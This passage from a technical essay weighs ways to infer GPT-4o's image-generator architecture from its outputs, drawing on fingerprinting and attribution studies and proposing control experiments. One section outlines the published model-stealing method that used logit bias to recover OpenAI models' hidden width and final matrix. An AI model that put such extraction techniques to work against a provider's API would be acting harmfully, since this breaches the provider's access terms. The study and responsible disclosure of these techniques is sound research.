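The most useful experiment would compare gpt-image-1's two fidelity settings, because only the input should change between them. Researchers could take 50 photographs of exactly 1024 by 1024 pixels and request ten copies of each at each setting, with the same prompt and medium output quality. They would then align each copy with its original before comparing pixels. The 1,000 copies would cost about $65. The experiment would not work with gpt-image-1.5, since a developer reports in a forum thread that OpenAI always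 bills that model's inputs at high fidelity.

A large improvement at high fidelity would mean that the coarse input had caused much of the drift. The remaining error has a consistent part and a random part. For $m$ copies $\hat{x}_i$ of one picture, with average $\bar{x}$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert\hat{x}_i-x\rVert^2=\lVert\bar{x}-x\rVert^2+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert\hat{x}_i-\bar{x}\rVert^2$$

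The first term on the right is large if every copy has the same fault, such as a yellow tint, which would suggest post-training or the decoder as the cause. The second is large if the copies differ, as they would if sampling were the main cause. A diffusion decoder's starting noise would also add to the second term, but mostly through differences in fine texture.

To check whether the decoder is what makes copies poor, researchers could ask gpt-image-1 to copy pictures it had generated itself, which its decoder can certainly produce. If those copies were as poor as copies of photographs, the decoder's limits would not be the main problem. Researchers could also look for the cause of a consistent tint by asking for cooler light. If that removed the tint, the decoder must be capable of the right colours, and the model's learned preferences would be the likelier cause.

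None of this would show whether the output tokens are discrete. The 22,716 colours don't show it either, because a decoder blends neighbouring tokens and can turn a small set of codes into many shades. A more direct test would be to request hundreds of plain grey cards in slightly different shades, using text alone, and average the colour within each 16 by 16 pixel patch. Averages that clustered around a limited number of shades would be good evidence for discrete tokens. A smooth spread would be weaker evidence for continuous tokens, because a large codebook or blending between neighbouring tokens could hide the gaps between shades.

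## The same kind of inference where the answer is known

Only a model's mistakes can reveal its design, including the order in which it draws. A model that made no mistakes would produce every picture exactly as often as it should, whichever of the candidate designs it used. A picture of two pixels, each black or white, shows why.

Suppose that the right frequencies are 40 per cent for black-black, 20 for black-white, 10 for white-black and 30 for white-white. An autoregressive model that works from left to right makes the left pixel black 60 per cent of the time. It then makes the right pixel black two thirds of the time after a black pixel, and a quarter of the time after a white one. A model that works from right to left makes the right pixel black half the time, and the left pixel black 80 per cent of the time if the right one is black and 40 per cent if it is white. Both produce black-white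 at the same rate:

$$0.6\times\tfrac{1}{3}=0.5\times 0.4=0.2$$

The other three pictures agree as well.

Diffusion can reach the same frequencies. Let one step of noise flip each pixel with a probability of one in ten. If the noisy picture is black-black, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the original was too:

$$\frac{0.4\times0.81}{0.4\times0.81+0.2\times0.09+0.1\times0.09+0.3\times0.01}\approx0.915$$

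A perfect denoiser draws an original with these probabilities for any noisy picture it receives. Over all the noisy pictures, it draws the originals 40, 20, 10 and 30 per cent of the time. A full diffusion model repeats such steps, starting from pixels set entirely by coin flips.

The ratio of probabilities that a classifier depends on is therefore 1 for every picture, so a million pictures would be no more useful than one. The same is true for pictures of any size.

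Real generators make mistakes. Suppose the left-to-right model draws black after white half the time instead of a quarter of the time. The frequencies become 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent. The left pixel is still black as often as it should be, but the right one is black too often, which suggests that the model drew the right pixel second. But a right-to-left model with different faults could produce the same wrong frequencies. This evidence is useful only to someone who knows which mistakes each design tends to make, and researchers can learn that only from models whose design is public.

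Zhang and colleagues describe one such tendency. A tokenizer has a limited list of codes, so it must represent rare visual patterns with the codes for common ones, and many programs never sample the least likely codes. Pictures made from discrete tokens should therefore lack some of the variety of photographs. The mechanism is plausible, but the detector they built around it flagged diffusion images almost as often as images made from discrete tokens.

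Timing, billing and partial results escape the limit, because they depend on how the program runs and not only on which pictures it produces.

### Reading a design from images

Asnani, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models*, tried to infer the designs of models from their images and could check every answer. They collected 1,000 images from each of 116 public models, of which 81 were generative adversarial networks and only 11 were autoregressive. One neural network estimated the model's fingerprint, a faint noise-like pattern in each image, and another used it to predict 25 properties of the model. Fifteen concerned the architecture, such as the number of layers and the type of normalization, and ten concerned the loss functions used in training.

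The researchers trained the system on 104 models and tested it on the other 12, then repeated this with three more sets of test models. They compared it with a baseline that always guesses the average or most common value. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false identifications.

| Predictions for unseen models | Baseline | Their system | Needed for practical use |
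|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical properties (error on a scale of 0 to 1) | 0.164 | 0.149 | Below 0.1 |
| Architectural categories (F1) | 0.612 | 0.718 | Above 0.9 |
| Loss functions (F1) | 0.751 | 0.813 | Above 0.9 |

The last column is the researchers' standard, which they based on the two most similar models in the collection, which differ in two of the 15 architectural properties. So the images contained information about the design, but too little to be useful by that standard.

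The system's accuracy also depended on what the pictures showed. For models that generate faces, the numerical error was 0.139 after training on other face models and 0.213 after training only on models of other subjects. Using ten images from a generator instead of one reduced the error from 0.215 to 0.151, but using 500 reduced it only to 0.146. Averaging removes errors specific to single images but leaves any error the system makes about the generator as a whole. In a later test on seven diffusion models, the numerical error was 0.189, even though the training data included some of the seven each time.

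I would not use these figures to judge claims about GPT-4o, because the largest of the 116 models had 267 million parameters and none of the 25 properties answers any of the five questions. The figures do show that a system can do better than guessing and still be wrong too often to rely on.

*Fingerprints of Super Resolution Networks* (2024) reports a more controlled version, using 180 upscaling models that the researchers built for it. They trained 18 classifiers to predict details of a model's design and training. The classifiers did best on models similar to those in their training data and worst on very different ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how different GPT-4o's generator is from the open models.

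### Naming the generator

More recent work has mostly focused on identifying which generator made an image rather than how that generator works, and has been much more successful. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network on patches of 64 by 64 pixels. The network correctly identified the generator for 95 per cent of the test images from 27 generators, including gpt-image-1.

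They also tested generators that were absent from training. In each of five trials, they trained the network on images from 17 generators and let it reject an image as unknown if its confidence was below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the network accepted 95 per cent of images from those 17 generators.

| Generator absent from training | Images rejected as unknown |
|---|---|
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
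| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| gpt-image-1 | 77% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Grok 2 | 13% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |

The network therefore confidently mislabelled 97 per cent of DALL·E 3's images, even though it could reject images, which Yan and colleagues' classifier could not.

Livne and colleagues also tested which features of an image the network relied on. On another collection, of 25 generators, the network identified the right one from a single patch 92 per cent of the time. A patch of that size covers 16 positions in gpt-image-1's high-quality grid, too few to show much about the order in which a model fills a picture. When the researchers added the fine texture of a generated image to a photograph, the network identified that image's generator more often as they made the texture stronger. The network's answer therefore depends on whatever produced the fine texture, which in GPT-4o's case could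 be a decoder or an upscaler.

A fingerprint can identify a generator without revealing its design. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) averaged the traces in sets of images to get each generator's fingerprint, then measured the distances between fingerprints. Playground v2 shares SDXL's architecture and autoencoder, but its developers trained it from scratch. Its fingerprint was about as far from the SDXL family (6.85) as from the first and second generations of Stable Diffusion (7.02 and 6.46).

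The fingerprint can also change while most of the generator stays the same. When Stable Diffusion 1.5 ran with the decoder from version 2.1, the method attributed all 24 sets of images to version 2.1. When SDXL ran at 512 pixels, the method attributed none of the sets to SDXL. After heavy retraining towards a style such as anime, it attributed only 1 of 360 sets to the original model. GPT-4o also went through heavy post-training, which may have changed its fingerprint too.

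More encouragingly, when they passed images from SDXL, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 through another family's autoencoder, at least 19 of each model's 24 sets were still attributed to the right family. Traces from before the decoder can evidently survive it, so a classifier that detects diffusion itself might be possible.

Older successes at this kind of inference may not help much with GPT-4o. *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) points out that most earlier work on unfamiliar generators dealt with adversarial networks or tried to identify only the architecture. According to Chen, Tan and colleagues, traces of architecture survive retraining in adversarial networks, but Playground v2 did not show the same for diffusion models.

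*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes another way to mistake one component of a generator for its whole architecture. In one test panel, its detector scored at least 0.999 at telling each latent diffusion model's images from real photographs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.856 on a diffusion model that works directly on pixels. The detector may partly recognise the decoder that latent diffusion models share. The paper notes exceptions, including two adversarial networks that were just as easy to detect although they have no such decoder.

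### An interface that gave away a number

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary API access to find the exact width of several OpenAI language models, meaning how many numbers the network uses to represent its state just before it outputs a token.

A language model ends by turning that state into one score for each token in its vocabulary:

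$$z=W\,g(p)$$

Here $g(p)$ is the state after prompt $p$, a list of $h$ numbers, and $W$ is a matrix that turns $g(p)$ into the list of scores $z$. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while $h$ is only a few thousand, so the scores can't vary freely. If the vocabulary had three tokens and $h$ were 2, the lists of scores for all prompts would lie on the same plane.

Carlini and colleagues sent many random prompts and stacked the lists of scores into a matrix $Q$. The number of independent directions among the lists, the rank of $Q$, can't exceed the width:

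$$\operatorname{rank}(Q)\le h$$

The rank grows with the number of prompts until it reaches the model's width. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model, it stopped at 2,048, which is the model's actual width. OpenAI's interface returned only the top few scores, but users could add a bias to chosen tokens. The researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores by changing the biases from one request to the next.

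They tested the method on six open models before relying on it. For five of them, the inferred width was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The proof guarantees a minimum width, which is the exact width only if the model uses all its dimensions.

OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovering each model's entire final matrix cost less than $20. The researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo and worked with OpenAI to confirm that the method had succeeded. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

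The method worked because the interface exposed numbers from just after the final layer, and because the shape of that layer restricts those numbers whatever the weights are. The pixels of a finished image, however, come after random sampling, decoding and rounding, and no candidate design restricts them in a way that is as easy to check.

The nearest equivalent is a limit on the number of possible pictures. With 14-bit tokens and a single-pass decoder, which adds no randomness, gpt-image-1 could produce at most $2^{58{,}240}$ different high-quality square pictures. No one could collect enough pictures to notice the limit. If independent requests for a plain grey card sometimes returned identical files, that would be decent evidence of such a decoder, provided that OpenAI was not reusing stored pictures or random seeds, but the absence of identical files would be only weak evidence against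 one.

An image interface that returned the probability of each image token would be far more informative. The number of probabilities returned could show how many codes there are, and the order of the tokens would be visible too.

### Open hybrids as controls

Before trusting a diffusion label for GPT-4o, researchers should check that the classifier gives the same label to models known to have a diffusion decoder. Suitable open models have existed since 2025.

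*X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Tencent whose design closely resembles the one on OpenAI's whiteboard. Its tokenizer turns a picture into discrete tokens from a list of 16,384 codes. A language model with 7 billion parameters predicts text and image tokens in one sequence, with the picture's height and width written before the image tokens. The decoder is FLUX.1-dev, an existing diffusion model, with an added layer that feeds it the tokens.

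BLIP3-o also puts the two parts in series, but Geng and colleagues describe a different connection, in which special query tokens extract continuous information from the autoregressive model to guide the diffusion model. BLIP3-o can therefore serve as a control for the decoder, but a less certain one for one-by-one prediction of image tokens. GLM-Image is another open model that combines an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder.

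No one seems to have published a test of a diffusion-or-autoregression classifier on any of the three hybrids. Yan and colleagues report none. Zhang and colleagues used seven autoregressive models, but all seven produce discrete tokens and none is one of the hybrids. *Fleet* (2026) includes several models that both interpret and generate images, such as BAGEL and Janus-Pro, but its detectors only separate real images from generated ones. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) comes closer to such a test by comparing images from models of this type with images from two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it studies how risky the images are.

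X-Omni would be a misleading control if the classifier was trained on FLUX images. Livne and colleagues found that HiDream, which reuses FLUX's autoencoder, grouped with the FLUX models. A classifier could likewise label X-Omni's images "diffusion" because it recognises FLUX, and then fail on a diffusion decoder it wasn't trained on.

### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would separate how a model chooses content from how it fills in detail. *Data Provenance for Image Auto-Regressive Generation* (2026) uses a range of open models that would be convenient for this, including VQ-Diffusion, which applies diffusion to discrete tokens.

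| | Single-pass decoder turns discrete tokens into pixels | Diffusion fills in the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Autoregressive model chooses the content** | LlamaGen, RAR, VAR, Infinity | X-Omni, GLM-Image |
| **Diffusion chooses the content** | VQ-Diffusion | FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5, pixel-space models |

The classifier would train on images from autoregressive models with single-pass decoders, images from ordinary diffusion models, and real photographs, and it could reject an image as unlike all three. Its training data would exclude the hybrids and VQ-Diffusion. If it labelled VQ-Diffusion's images "diffusion", it would be responding to how the model chooses tokens rather than to its decoder. Emu3.5 would be an especially good test because its two decoders are interchangeable.

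A test on models with known architectures should exclude those that are both autoregressive and diffusion models. In *D-AR* (2025), for example, successive tokens guide successive steps of a diffusion process, so generating the tokens in sequence also carries out the diffusion.

**Resolution and compression.** Every generator would receive the same prompts and produce images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which would exclude many older autoregressive models. Resizing the images afterwards would not be an adequate substitute, because SDXL's fingerprint changed when the model itself ran at 512 pixels. Researchers would then save every file in the same format with the same settings, because mismatched processing can cause false alarms. When Chen, Tan and colleagues calibrated their method on unprocessed images and tested it on processed ones, its false-alarm rate rose from 2 to 35 per cent.

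Researchers should test the classifier on generators it wasn't trained on, because its accuracy on new images from familiar generators would be little evidence of how well it works on GPT-4o. For each test, they should remove one generator from the training data, along with everything that shares its weights, tokenizer or decoder, and retrain the classifier. To test on X-Omni, for example, they should also remove FLUX and HiDream.

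To estimate the error rate, researchers could treat each generator as a single observation and count it as "diffusion" if at least 90 per cent of its 500 images get that label. They should choose this rule before looking at GPT-4o's images, just as Pandey wrote down four predictions before retraining a detector. Generating the 500 images with gpt-image-1 at medium quality would cost about $21.

Suppose that the classifier labels all three hybrids correctly and makes no mistakes on ten unrelated generators with single-pass token decoders. If $k$ of $n$ generators have received a label, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next similar one will receive it at $(k+1)/(n+2)$. A diffusion label for GPT-4o would then favour a diffusion decoder by:

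$$\frac{(3+1)/(3+2)}{(0+1)/(10+2)}=9.6\text{ to }1$$

| Single-pass generators wrongly labelled diffusion | Support for a diffusion decoder | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| 1 of 10 | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| 0 of 10 | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |
| 0 of 22 | 19.2 to 1 | 95% |

I would call a result conclusive only at about 95 per cent certainty, which here requires no errors on 22 unrelated generators. There may not be that many open generators, and with ten, even a perfect record would make a diffusion decoder likely but not proven. These figures also assume that GPT-4o's generator differs from the classifier's training data no more than the open models did, and the confident mistakes about DALL·E 3 are a reason to doubt that.

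The classifier might reject GPT-4o's images, as Livne and colleagues' network rejected most of those from gpt-image-1. The experiment would then be inconclusive, which is still better than forcing the classifier to pick a class.

### What a correct label would offer interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a network computes by examining its internal activity. They can't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released the weights, so they have to study an open model. A correct label for GPT-4o's architecture, even a coarse one, would help them choose which one.

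If GPT-4o combines an autoregressive model with a diffusion decoder, X-Omni is a better substitute than FLUX alone. In X-Omni, researchers could hold the image tokens fixed and run the decoder several times with different noise. If a word were misspelled the same way every time, the fault would probably be in the tokens. If the spelling varied, that would suggest a fault in the decoder. Researchers could also change the language model's activity before it produced the tokens and see how the picture changed. If GPT-4o instead works like Transfusion, a better substitute would be a model that denoises the whole picture within the transformer. Such a model has no finished sequence of image tokens, so experiments that depend on one could not be run on it.

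The label would not give researchers GPT-4o's weights or activations. It also would not guarantee that a finding in X-Omni holds for GPT-4o, because training can change a design's behaviour a great deal. Geng and colleagues report that X-Omni produced distorted bodies and incorrect text after supervised training, and that reinforcement learning then greatly improved both. Conclusions drawn before that stage about how its errors accumulate might not have held afterwards, even though the architecture was the same.

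A finding from an open model is therefore best treated as a prediction about GPT-4o. Researchers can use the API to test predictions about visible behaviour, such as which words the model misspells or which details vary between attempts, but not claims about particular layers or internal features.
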